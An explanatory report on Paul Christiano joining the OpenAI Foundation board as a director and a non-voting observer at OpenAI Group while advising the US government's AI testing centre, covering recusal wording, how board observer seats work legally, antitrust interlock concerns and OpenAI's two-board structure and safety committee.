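# Non-voting board observers and recusal rules for government advisers on AI company boards

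## Company boards, observers and government advisers

A non-voting board observer may attend a company's board meetings and receive its board papers, but is not a director and has no vote. Investors often take observer seats in young companies. Recusal means staying out of a matter because of a conflict of interest, as judges and officials routinely do. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a serving adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. His appointment involved both observer status and recusal.

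Christiano became a voting director of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and joined its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety across all of OpenAI and can halt a model's release. At the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC (a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), he became a non-voting observer. He also stayed in government. In *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation gave his current job as Senior Tech Advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He therefore helps oversee the safety of OpenAI's models while advising an agency that tests such models.

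In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He did not think that AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he asked the rest of the world to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He does not mention CAISI, recusal or the observer seat in the statement, so the main source for those is the Foundation's announcement.

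### Directors, observers and conflicts

A board of directors is the small group that appoints and can dismiss an organisation's chief executive, approves its largest decisions and supervises the people who run it day to day. Each director has a vote and owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care (to prepare, ask questions and understand a decision before taking it) and with loyalty (to put the organisation's interests ahead of personal ones). The duty of loyalty depends on the type of organisation. A charity such as the Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors serve its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' returns alongside the company's stated purpose.

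An observer attends board meetings, usually receives the same papers as the directors, and may well influence the discussion. But observers have no vote, and attending meetings does not by itself give them a director's duties. Christiano is therefore a director in the full legal sense at the Foundation, but only a non-voting observer at the company it controls.

A conflict of interest is a tie or interest that could affect, or appear to affect, how someone performs a duty. It need not involve misconduct. A government adviser who sits on the board of an AI developer and also helps to grade that developer's models has a conflict even if he grades them fairly, because nobody outside could tell whether he had favoured the company. One remedy is recusal, which US ethics rules also call disqualification. Recusal is stricter than abstention, because an official who recuses himself should keep out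 of the discussion and the advice as well as the decision, while a director who abstains can join the discussion and then decline to vote.

### The wording of the footnote

The OpenAI Foundation dealt with the conflict in one sentence at the end of its announcement, below the standard paragraphs about the organisation: "As a Senior Technical Advisor", Christiano "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The Foundation did not define any of these terms.

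The footnote's opening words tie the recusal to Christiano's role as an adviser at CAISI. Other readings make little sense, since a director of the OpenAI Foundation who recused himself from all OpenAI-related matters would have nothing left to do. The footnote therefore does not limit what he does inside OpenAI. It would not require him to leave the room if the SSC discussed the results of a CAISI test of an OpenAI model, or how the company should respond to a request from the Commerce Department. The Foundation may have internal rules for such a case, as many boards do, but the announcement does not describe any.

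He recuses himself from "OpenAI-related matters" and "all model evaluations." The first category clearly covers a test agreement with OpenAI, but the footnote does not make clear whether it covers a testing standard that would apply to every large developer, including OpenAI. The second is broader because it also covers evaluations of competitors' models, meaning structured tests of what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. An adviser with a seat at OpenAI has an evident conflict when a rival's model is tested, so the breadth is sensible, although the Foundation gave no reason for it.

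Christiano owes the duty to stay out of government matters to the government, but the public statement of it came from the organisation whose board he was joining. The footnote does not include a start date or the name of any official who approved the arrangement or would check that he keeps to it.

The announcement is also somewhat awkward about his government work, which is a qualification in the main text and the reason for a recusal in the footnote. The OpenAI Foundation credited him with experience "spanning two administrations" and with work on evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones), including capabilities that bear on national security. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, said this experience would strengthen the Foundation board's oversight. Both descriptions can be true, because the knowledge that makes an official useful to a company's board is very often what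 creates the conflict. A company that wanted board members with no such ties would lose a good deal of expertise.

### How the press described the appointment

Some early coverage got the arrangement wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the board of directors of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, and described his advisory job at CAISI in the past tense. The Foundation's announcement contradicts both points, and the Foundation is the better authority on who sits on its boards. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, published on 11 September, correctly described the seat as non-voting and called Christiano a technology adviser to the US government.

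These are small errors that any quickly written news story can contain, but they remove everything unusual about the case. The Axios version describes a former official joining a company's board, which is a familiar event with its own rules and critics. If Christiano were a director of OpenAI Group, he would have a vote and a director's duties there rather than an observer seat. He would also have no current government work to recuse himself from if he had left CAISI.

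Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, already combined an OpenAI Foundation directorship with an observer seat at the company. Christiano's arrangement differed in that he also had a government post. A commenter pointed out Kolter's two roles under *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, the copy of Christiano's statement on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers.

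### What CAISI is

CAISI is the US government's office for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Articles from late 2026 use both abbreviations for the same office.

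The US center for AI safety's relationship with AI companies was voluntary at first. Under President Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office also lacked a firm legal basis. In June 2026 a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding had passed only the House Science Committee, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the office had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

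Companies have reason to care what even so small an office finds. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a wire report of October 2026, the centre evaluates models for both safety and capabilities and plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before their developers deploy them. A bad result at that stage could embarrass a developer or delay a product. A tester would also learn things about unreleased models that competitors would want to know. An adviser with a seat at one of those competitors therefore raises concerns about both favouritism and access to information, and the concern about information would remain even if his advice were impeccable.

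### Christiano's route into government

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits the technique with enabling the rollout of modern chatbots. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human interests.

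Christiano entered government in 2024 as head of safety at what was then the AI Safety Institute, giving up a seat on the trust that helps choose the directors of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He was head of safety until 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wrote the introduction to Christiano's published lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Wiblin describes him as still an adviser to the agency, with ARC as his primary role. The government post that overlaps with his OpenAI board seat therefore appears to be this secondary role, not his earlier senior position.

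Christiano, who previously worked at OpenAI, was asked on LessWrong whether he had held OpenAI shares while employed at NIST. He replied that he had no equity in the company when he joined NIST and has none now. That rules out the most direct financial conflict, but others may remain, because he is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI Group.

The sharpest criticism in *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* came from a commenter who had also worked at OpenAI. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community, that affiliation with OpenAI had led researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity, and that by joining the board Christiano was giving up the freedom to describe these companies honestly. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to specialise in joining powerful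 institutions and talking sense to them, giving up their public voice, while others stay outside and speak freely. On that view, Christiano had already given up his public voice when he went into government, and might as well work with OpenAI too. The disagreement depends on whether someone inside an institution can change what it does more than it changes what he is willing to say. Neither side offered much evidence beyond its own experience.

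### What is public about the dual role

Christiano still held the government post in November 2026, according to two accounts. On 11 November, BetaKit reported that he "works as senior technical advisor" at the centre and listed this alongside his posts at ARC and the OpenAI Foundation. In late November, Wiblin introduced him as "still an advisor today". Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him on 16 November as the former head of AI safety at the institute and did not mention the advisory job, but the two positions are different, so the omission does not suggest that he had left it. His status after November is unconfirmed.

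The terms of his recusal are harder to establish. News coverage up to late November contains no ethics agreement (the document in which an official sets out how he will avoid conflicts), no statement by CAISI or the Commerce Department about the dual role, and no question about it from a member of Congress. The congressional questions to the centre that ABC News describes began in August, before the appointment, and concerned why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The lack of a published agreement is poor evidence that there is none. One could be on a government website but unreported, or it could be private. Ethics agreements of officials whom the Senate confirms are normally public, but agencies usually keep their arrangements with advisers in their files. The Foundation's footnote is therefore the only public account of what Christiano has undertaken to do. Basic details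 are still missing, such as how many days a year he works for the government, on which some of the ethics rules depend.

The case raises two separate questions. The first is what a person can do at OpenAI Group if he hears the board's discussions but has no vote, which depends on corporate law and whatever terms OpenAI has set for its observers. The second is what an adviser at CAISI must stay out of while he sits on the board of an organisation that controls an AI developer. Federal ethics law governs this, and it would apply even without the observer seat, because Christiano is a full director of the Foundation. Recusal at CAISI, however complete, would not change his powers at OpenAI Group.

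## How a non-voting observer seat works

A non-voting observer's rights come almost entirely from a contract. Corporate law sets out directors' powers and duties in some detail, but the law firm Stradley Ronon points out that few statutes or court decisions address observers, so it advises companies and investors to write a detailed agreement. If the contract doesn't mention committees, the observer has no right to attend their meetings, and an observer who hasn't agreed to confidentiality may have no duty of confidentiality.

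Investors developed the role for their own purposes. *The Impact Observer*, by the law professors Packin and Alon-Beck (2026), traces it to the "board-visitation" clauses that venture capitalists began putting in their term sheets in the 1980s. When a startup raises money today, the lead investor may get to choose a director, while the others usually get only an observer or a quarterly update from management. *The Board Observer*, by Gasaway and Winter (2025), attributes the growth of the practice to larger funding rounds and to founders with enough bargaining power to refuse investors a board seat. Lenders to companies in trouble also use observers, because they want news more often than monthly or quarterly accounts can provide. An expert with no money in the company, such as Christiano at OpenAI Group, is an unusual observer, and some of the standard terms would suit him badly.

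### The usual terms

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture investors, publishes model contracts that investors and startups can adapt. In the October 2025 version of the investors' rights agreement from NVCA (2025), the observer clause is a single optional paragraph. Under it, the company must invite the investor's representative to every board meeting "in a nonvoting observer capacity". The company must also give him copies of all the notices, minutes, consents and other materials that it gives the directors. (Consents are decisions that directors take in writing, without a meeting.)

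Receiving the papers beforehand matters as much as attending, because an observer who first hears of a proposal in the meeting can rarely ask a good question about it. However, the clause sets no minimum notice period, and under an optional phrase the company sends the observer his papers "promptly following provision to the directors", so he may get them after the directors do.

The model clause covers meetings of the board but does not mention its committees, where boards do much of their detailed work. Many contracts cover both. Gasaway and Winter describe committee access as typical, and a sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* entitles the observer to attend every meeting of the board "and any committee thereof". An observer who signed the NVCA wording unamended could attend every board meeting and still be excluded from audit or safety committee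 meetings.

Whether an observer may speak is also negotiable, and for someone without a vote, the right to speak is probably the most valuable term in the contract. A practitioner interviewed by OnBoard, which sells board software, said that some companies hope the observer will be "simply a fly on the wall", while at others observers are among the most respected voices in the room. The NVCA clause doesn't address speaking, but a clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Board Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* gives the investor's representative a right to "attend and participate". Packin and Alon-Beck, citing a Delaware court's opinion of March 2025, note that observers appointed by a stockholder of Desktop Metal, a maker of 3D printers, spoke while the board was deliberating about a merger.

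The company's right to exclude the observer is the most important limit on the seat. Under the NVCA clause, the company may withhold any information, or keep the observer out of all or part of a meeting, if his access would be reasonably likely to:

- harm the privilege that protects the company's legal advice;
- disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information;
- put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

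The company may also exclude the observer from any part of a meeting that relates "solely" to a subject on which he or his investor may have a conflict of interest. An optional ground for exclusion applies if the investor or its representative is a competitor. Exclusion differs from recusal because the company, not the person with the conflict, makes the decision.

These grounds vary widely in breadth. The conflict ground is narrow because the word "solely" excludes any discussion that mixes a conflicted subject with other business. "Highly confidential information" could describe most of what a safety expert at an AI developer would want to see, including the abilities of unreleased models and weaknesses in the company's security. The clause does not require the directors to vote on an exclusion or the company to tell the observer what he missed. A company could therefore keep a great deal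 from an observer without breaking the contract. An observer with bargaining power would do well to ask for a narrower list of grounds.

The observer must agree to keep everything he receives confidential. The investor may use confidential information only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. It may share the information with its lawyers and accountants, with its own partners and affiliates in the ordinary course of business, and with a buyer of its shares who accepts the same terms. It may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it promptly tells the company and tries to limit the disclosure. In a footnote, NVCA suggests that the parties consider barring the sharing of information with competitors.

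All of this assumes an observer who reports to an investor. An observer who attended for the public's benefit would need a different statement of purpose, and the parties would have to agree on whom, if anyone, the observer could tell about a danger. The exception for disclosures required by law would not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, although whistleblower laws might protect such a warning.

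Under older contracts, observers had to do more than keep information secret. Another sample from the Law Insider collection requires the observer to hold information "in confidence and trust" and "act in a fiduciary manner" with it. NVCA removed similar language from its model contract in 2020, according to Gasaway and Winter. Observers now often sign something close to the company's standard nondisclosure agreement.

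The seat usually lasts as long as the investor owns an agreed number of shares. The investor alone chooses who fills it, and under the first Law Insider clause, it appoints and removes its observer by writing to the board. The right ends just before the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. NVCA explains that a listed company can tell investors only what it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In the model, the right also stops while the investor is under sanctions and, optionally, when someone buys the company. An observer with no shares lacks this security of tenure and depends on whatever the company, or the body that sent the observer, has promised.

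### Lawyer-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyer from an opponent in court, so that people can ask for frank legal advice without fear that it will become evidence against them. Because the protection depends on confidentiality, a court may decide that a client who let an outsider listen gave up the privilege. The other side can then demand the lawyer's memo and the minutes of the discussion.

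Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, treats directors as joint clients with the corporation for purposes of attorney-client privilege. Observers do not have that status, and Gasaway and Winter write that sharing legal advice with them would in most circumstances destroy any claim of privilege.

Suppose an AI system damages another company's network and the developer's lawyer briefs the board on whether the developer is liable. Attorney-client privilege lets the developer withhold the briefing in a later lawsuit if only directors attend, but if an observer is also there, the plaintiff can argue that the developer waived the privilege. The plaintiff can argue this even if the observer never repeats what he heard, because the argument rests on his presence. Even a strict confidentiality agreement would often not solve the problem.

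A careful company will therefore ask its observers to leave when the board takes legal advice about lawsuits, government investigations or the risks of a product launch. Boards often hear their worst news in these meetings. The company can put the legal advice in a separate part of the agenda so that observers miss only that part. But a company that wanted privacy for other reasons could label too much of the discussion as legal, and the excluded observers would find it hard to tell.

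### Observers and directors compared

The comparison below follows Gasaway and Winter's account of Delaware law, with the usual contract terms for observers.

| | Director | Non-voting observer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Votes on every matter before the board | None |
| Fiduciary duty | Owes care and loyalty to the corporation | Owes none merely as an observer; his obligations come from his contract |
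| Right to information | Generally unfettered access, as a matter of law | Only what the contract grants, usually without privileged or highly sensitive papers |
| Liability | Breach of fiduciary duty, and securities claims over misleading offering documents | Mainly negligence, breach of contract and insider trading |
| Legal defences | Courts defer to honest and careful business judgements; directors may rely in good faith on company records | No equivalent deference or statutory protection |
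| Insurance and indemnity | Normally from the company | Usually from the investor that appointed him, unless the company agrees to provide it |

An observer is harder to sue than a director but has less protection if he is sued. A plaintiff can still sue him for misusing confidential information, for example, and he would have to pay for his defence even if the claim were frivolous. Companies do not often add observers to their directors' insurance. Doing so has a drawback, because these policies typically exclude disputes between people they cover. A venture capital firm's insurance generally covers the observers it sends, but an independent expert would need to negotiate an indemnity from the company.

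An observer who learns important unpublished news in a board meeting and then trades the company's securities may be committing fraud, just as a voting director may be. Gasaway and Winter suggest that an investor who wants to be free to trade should have its observer stop attending board meetings.

### Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals

In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider whether investors could sue board observers as if they were directors over a misleading share offering. It decided that they could not. Tibet, a holding company that controlled a Chinese manufacturer of traditional Tibetan medicines, had named two non-voting board observers in its registration statement, the disclosure document for its public offering. Hayden Zou was an early investor, and L. McCarthy Downs was a managing director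 of the investment bank placing the shares, which had chosen them both. Tibet warned investors that the two men could not vote but "may nevertheless significantly influence the outcome of matters" before the board.

Tibet did not disclose that Yunnan had defaulted on a government loan, or that the Chinese government had then frozen Yunnan's assets. After the IPO, a Chinese bank auctioned off those assets, Nasdaq halted trading in Tibet's shares, and the price fell sharply. Shareholders sued Zou and Downs, among others, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933.

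Under Section 11, investors do not have to prove that a defendant meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they relied on the false statement. But they can sue only certain people, including anyone whom the registration statement names, with that person's consent, as a director or a "person performing similar functions". The trial judge thought a jury should decide whether this covered the observers, because people with significant influence over a board arguably had more power than a director, who could cast only one vote.

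The appeals court reversed him by two votes to one. Judge Hardiman, writing for the majority, held that the statute concerns how the document names a person, which made the observers' real conduct in the boardroom irrelevant. He then compared the two men with directors, who manage a company by voting, owe it fiduciary duties and can lose their seats in a shareholder vote. Zou and Downs differed on each point:

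- They had no vote.
- Their loyalty was to the bank and not to Tibet's shareholders.
- Their seats would end automatically, once the new investors' stake fell below 5% or the share price had stayed at $24 or more for 15 trading days in a row, so shareholders had no chance to remove them.

Hardiman rejected the argument that influence made up for the missing vote. He reasoned that an observer who "may" influence a board has received no power from anyone, even if his influence is large. He compared the observers to a respected investment analyst with good access to a company's managers. The board might listen closely to the analyst, but nobody would call him a director. The comparison is persuasive, because otherwise any trusted consultant could become liable for a share offering. Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that Congress had chosen the word "similar", not "identical", and that the majority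 demanded too close a resemblance.

The decision is narrower than some summaries suggest. It concerns one part of one statute, and Hardiman noted that shareholders could still use other laws against people who commit fraud. He also wrote that being called observers would not have protected the two men if Tibet had described them as having directors' formal powers. Not every observer would be in the same position, because one invited by the company or sent by its controlling owner might have quite different loyalties from a bank's representative.

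Other legal tests depend on what a person actually does. UK law treats someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow as a shadow director. In Delaware, a stockholder who actually controls the board takes on fiduciary duties, as Packin and Alon-Beck explain. The SEC argued in 2002 that a person's title does not settle whether he is a director under the rules on insiders' share trading, although it thought that access to secrets and help with policy were not enough by themselves to make him one. An observer can therefore persuade the board without much legal risk, but one whose instructions it routinely obeyed could acquire a director's duties.

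### How common observers are

Observers are close to standard among US venture investors. Packin and Alon-Beck report in *Board Observers* that 82% of the venture capital investors in an NVCA survey of finance chiefs in late 2023 used them, including every investor with more than $500 million under management. Gasaway and Winter report that 21% of the firms in the survey planned to appoint more. The 82% figure appears in most writing on the subject, but it is a rough indication at best. Packin and Alon-Beck describe their survey evidence, including this survey, as exploratory and drawn from small, self-selected samples.

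US public companies very rarely have observers. They already publish regular reports, and their investors have other ways to put pressure on management. Observers are more common in France. *Why large listed companies use board observers* (Löflund, Redor and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of large French listed companies with an observer, or *censeur*, at 25%, based on data from hundreds of annual reports for 2010 to 2022.

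By their account, some smaller and younger companies use the seat to attract busy executives who do not want a director's workload or legal risk. Others use it to get around the rules on board size and composition. A French board may have at most 18 members, no more than a third of its directors may be over 70, and at least 40% must be women, but observers do not count towards any of these limits. A company with too many directors over 70 can make one of them an observer and carry on much as before. Companies also use the seat as a trial, and about a quarter of observers later become directors.

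Löflund and colleagues propose keeping observers free of liability so that good people still accept the role, but counting them towards the quotas and requiring shareholder votes, term limits and more disclosure. This seems a sensible compromise. An informal seat is useful partly because few rules apply to it, but the lack of rules can also make it hard for outsiders to know what the observer does.

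### Influence without a vote

The best quantitative evidence on observers' influence comes from share prices, and two recent studies appear to disagree. Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala summarised theirs in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2026). They used the mandatory SEC filings of activist investors, who buy large stakes in companies to change how they are run. When a filing announced that the activist had obtained an observer seat, the company's share price fell relative to what it would have done without one.

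Activists may settle for observers at companies that were already in trouble, so Lee and Muthyala tried to account for this using regional differences in litigation risk. Activists from areas with many shareholder lawsuits face more risk as directors, which gives them more reason to accept an observer seat whatever the state of the target company. The negative effect remained when the researchers used only this variation. Companies with activist observers were also less likely to attract a takeover, more likely to go into liquidation or lose their stock market listing, and less profitable in later years. Lee and Muthyala acknowledge that they have not proved that observers caused the fall in profitability.

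By contrast, Blomkvist and Redor (2026) found in *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?* that investors responded favourably to observer appointments in general, as measured by share price movements around the announcements. The response was stronger for observers who brought resources to the company or monitored its management.

The two results may be compatible, because an observer could be worse than a voting director but better than no appointment. Lee and Muthyala studied activists who could have demanded a full seat, so an observer was a disappointing outcome and perhaps a sign that the two sides had compromised. Blomkvist and Redor included people whom companies might have wanted for their expertise and might not otherwise have appointed at all.

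Share prices are also a poor guide to whether an observer can make a company safer, because they reflect what investors expect to earn. An observer who did his job by persuading the board to delay a dangerous but profitable product might well lower the share price.

In *The Impact Observer*, Packin and Alon-Beck propose a role closer to a safety expert's. Their "impact observer" would sit in the boardroom of a company with a public mission, receive the directors' papers, and warn the company if it drifts from its mission or neglects a long-term risk. They argue that a person without a vote or a director's liability can ask awkward questions more freely. Lee and Muthyala treat the same features as weaknesses, because someone with no vote and little legal liability has less power to force a change and less reason to try.

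Experience does not yet show who is right. In June 2025, Packin and Alon-Beck surveyed about a dozen lawyers and investment professionals at a New York University centre. Most expected an impact observer to notice problems with a company's mission sooner than its directors would, while a few feared that the role would be cosmetic. These answers were only predictions. An observer probably helps most when the directors already want to hear from him, since a board that does not can note his concerns and proceed.

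### Microsoft's and Apple's seats at OpenAI

OpenAI's first well-known board observer came from Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days under a reconstituted board, and at the end of that month OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Dee Templeton, a senior Microsoft executive, held the seat until July 2024, according to Gizmodo.

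The seat had two fairly clear attractions for Microsoft. The company would no longer be the last to hear of a crisis at a business it depended on, and it avoided the legal difficulty of putting a director on the board of a possible competitor. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, Packin and Alon-Beck likewise described the seat as a strategic asset that gave Microsoft insight into OpenAI's governance while respecting antitrust law.

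They also saw a weakness in it, because an observer from Microsoft could attend OpenAI's meetings and pass on what she heard. During the same period, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and his team from Inflection, another AI developer, so it was becoming better able to compete with OpenAI while it held the observer seat. A contract like NVCA's would have allowed OpenAI to exclude her from sensitive discussions, but the seat becomes less useful the more often a company does that.

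Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, after about eight months. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Packin and Alon-Beck attribute the departure to scrutiny from regulators. Both explanations could be true, though companies rarely give up useful access just because things are going well.

Bloomberg reported in early July 2024 that Phil Schiller, the head of Apple's App Store, would become an observer at OpenAI under an agreement to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices. If Apple and Microsoft had both held seats, two competitors would have heard the same board discussions. When Microsoft gave up its seat, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take up its seat. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors, which would keep them informed but leave OpenAI in control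 of the agenda. Its later observers, Kolter and Christiano, came from its own nonprofit.

### Competition law and shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, an arrangement known as an interlocking directorate. The rule is meant to keep a shared director from passing prices, plans or product details from one company to the other, or helping the two avoid competing. Courts and agencies have also applied it to two people who represent the same investor on competing boards.

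In early 2025 the ban applied only if each company had capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $51.38 million, and it did not apply if either company's competing sales were below $5.138 million, according to the law firm BCLP. Large AI developers would easily exceed both thresholds, so the main question is whether the ban covers observers.

Companies long assumed that section 8 of the Clayton Act did not apply to board observers, so an investor that could not lawfully put a director on a competitor's board would ask for an observer seat instead. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Musk v. Altman, put that assumption in doubt. Mondaq reported that Musk claimed OpenAI and Microsoft had broken section 8 through Templeton, the observer, and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had earlier been a director of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the issue was moot because both had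 left.

On 10 January 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued to the court in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that section 8 prohibits interlocks "regardless of form" (quoted in the DealLawyers.com post *Director Interlocks*, 2025). The law firm Cadwalader took this to mean that observers fall under the same prohibitions as directors and officers. Packin and Alon-Beck read the filing a little more cautiously, as a warning that observers may count as directors in some circumstances and that companies cannot use them to evade the ban.

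The agencies also rejected OpenAI's argument that the departures had ended the matter, writing that a resignation does not by itself make a section 8 claim moot. Otherwise, a company could keep an unlawful observer until somebody sued, remove him, and do the same again later. The agencies took no position on the facts Musk alleged, as Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* notes, so they did not accuse Microsoft or OpenAI of breaking the law.

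The filing came in the last days of the Biden administration but had Republican support. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected only to a separate argument about section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair competition more broadly. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman under President Trump shortly afterwards. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still treated the filing as a sign that companies should expect closer attention.

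But a statement of interest does not bind a court. The judge denied Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025, and a year later Packin and Alon-Beck still relied on the agencies' filing, not a court ruling, for the view that observers can create an interlock. The safest conclusion is that an observer from a competitor is now a legal risk, though perhaps not a violation.

The agencies' position also matters for safety experts. If observers count as directors, an expert who observed board meetings at two rival AI developers could violate section 8, even if he owned no shares and attended only to discuss safety. An observer with no role at a competing company creates no interlock, whichever view of the law prevails.

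The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its reviews can cover a foreign investor's right to appoint an observer at a US company in a sensitive field, even if the investor has no control over the company. NVCA's model agreement warns of this and describes the usual solution, a side letter stating that the foreign investor will not get an observer.

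### Amazon's and Google's rights at Anthropic

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest technology investors. Amazon said in 2024 that its investment gave it neither a director nor an observer at the company. The New York Times reported in March 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or observer.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024 and decided not to open a full investigation of either. It found that the merger rules did not apply to the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' share of the UK market were too small. It also concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, a UK test that requires much less than control.

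Such a finding is easier to reach when an investor has no board seat, but the investor can still influence the company. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with much of its computing capacity, and a company listens to a supplier it cannot easily replace.

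## The observer seats in OpenAI's two-board structure

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano observe the OpenAI Group board on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the Group. An investor's observer who dislikes what he hears can usually do little more than report back to the investor, but Kolter and Christiano are voting directors of the Foundation, which can replace the Group's directors. However, almost all of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the Group's board, so the Foundation may be reluctant to use that power.

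### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed letting the business run itself while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI completed a revised version, which it calls the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, which became OpenAI Group PBC.

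The Foundation controls the company without owning most of it. At the recapitalization it held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A special class of shares, Class N, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint Group directors and the power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove a Group director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by a former OpenAI employee and advocates who had opposed the original plan.

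In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. All except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In July the Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. In September Christiano joined the Foundation's board only. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the Group's board.

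OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because two boards that disagreed about basic strategy could paralyse a company. But the overlap makes it awkward for the Foundation to use its main power, which is to dismiss Group directors. Dismissal would need six of eleven votes, and at least four of those would have to come from the director's colleagues on the Group board.

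### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI made similar commitments to California and Delaware. The fullest public text is the memorandum of understanding it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection", and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises its conditions.

Both agreements keep the SSC at the Foundation. When the committee started in May 2024, Taylor chaired it, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reconstituted it that September under Kolter, without Altman, and gave it the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

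Under the California memorandum, the SSC oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the Group that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send California a copy of the contract but has not published it.

Under the same memorandum, the committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The members may rely on their own judgement, so the company cannot defeat an objection just by showing that the model passed its tests.

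Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* slightly overstates the SSC's power by describing it as having final authority over releases. The Foundation promised California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent. The full Foundation board, which includes nine Group directors, could therefore probably weaken the committee, although its directors would still owe their duties to the charitable mission.

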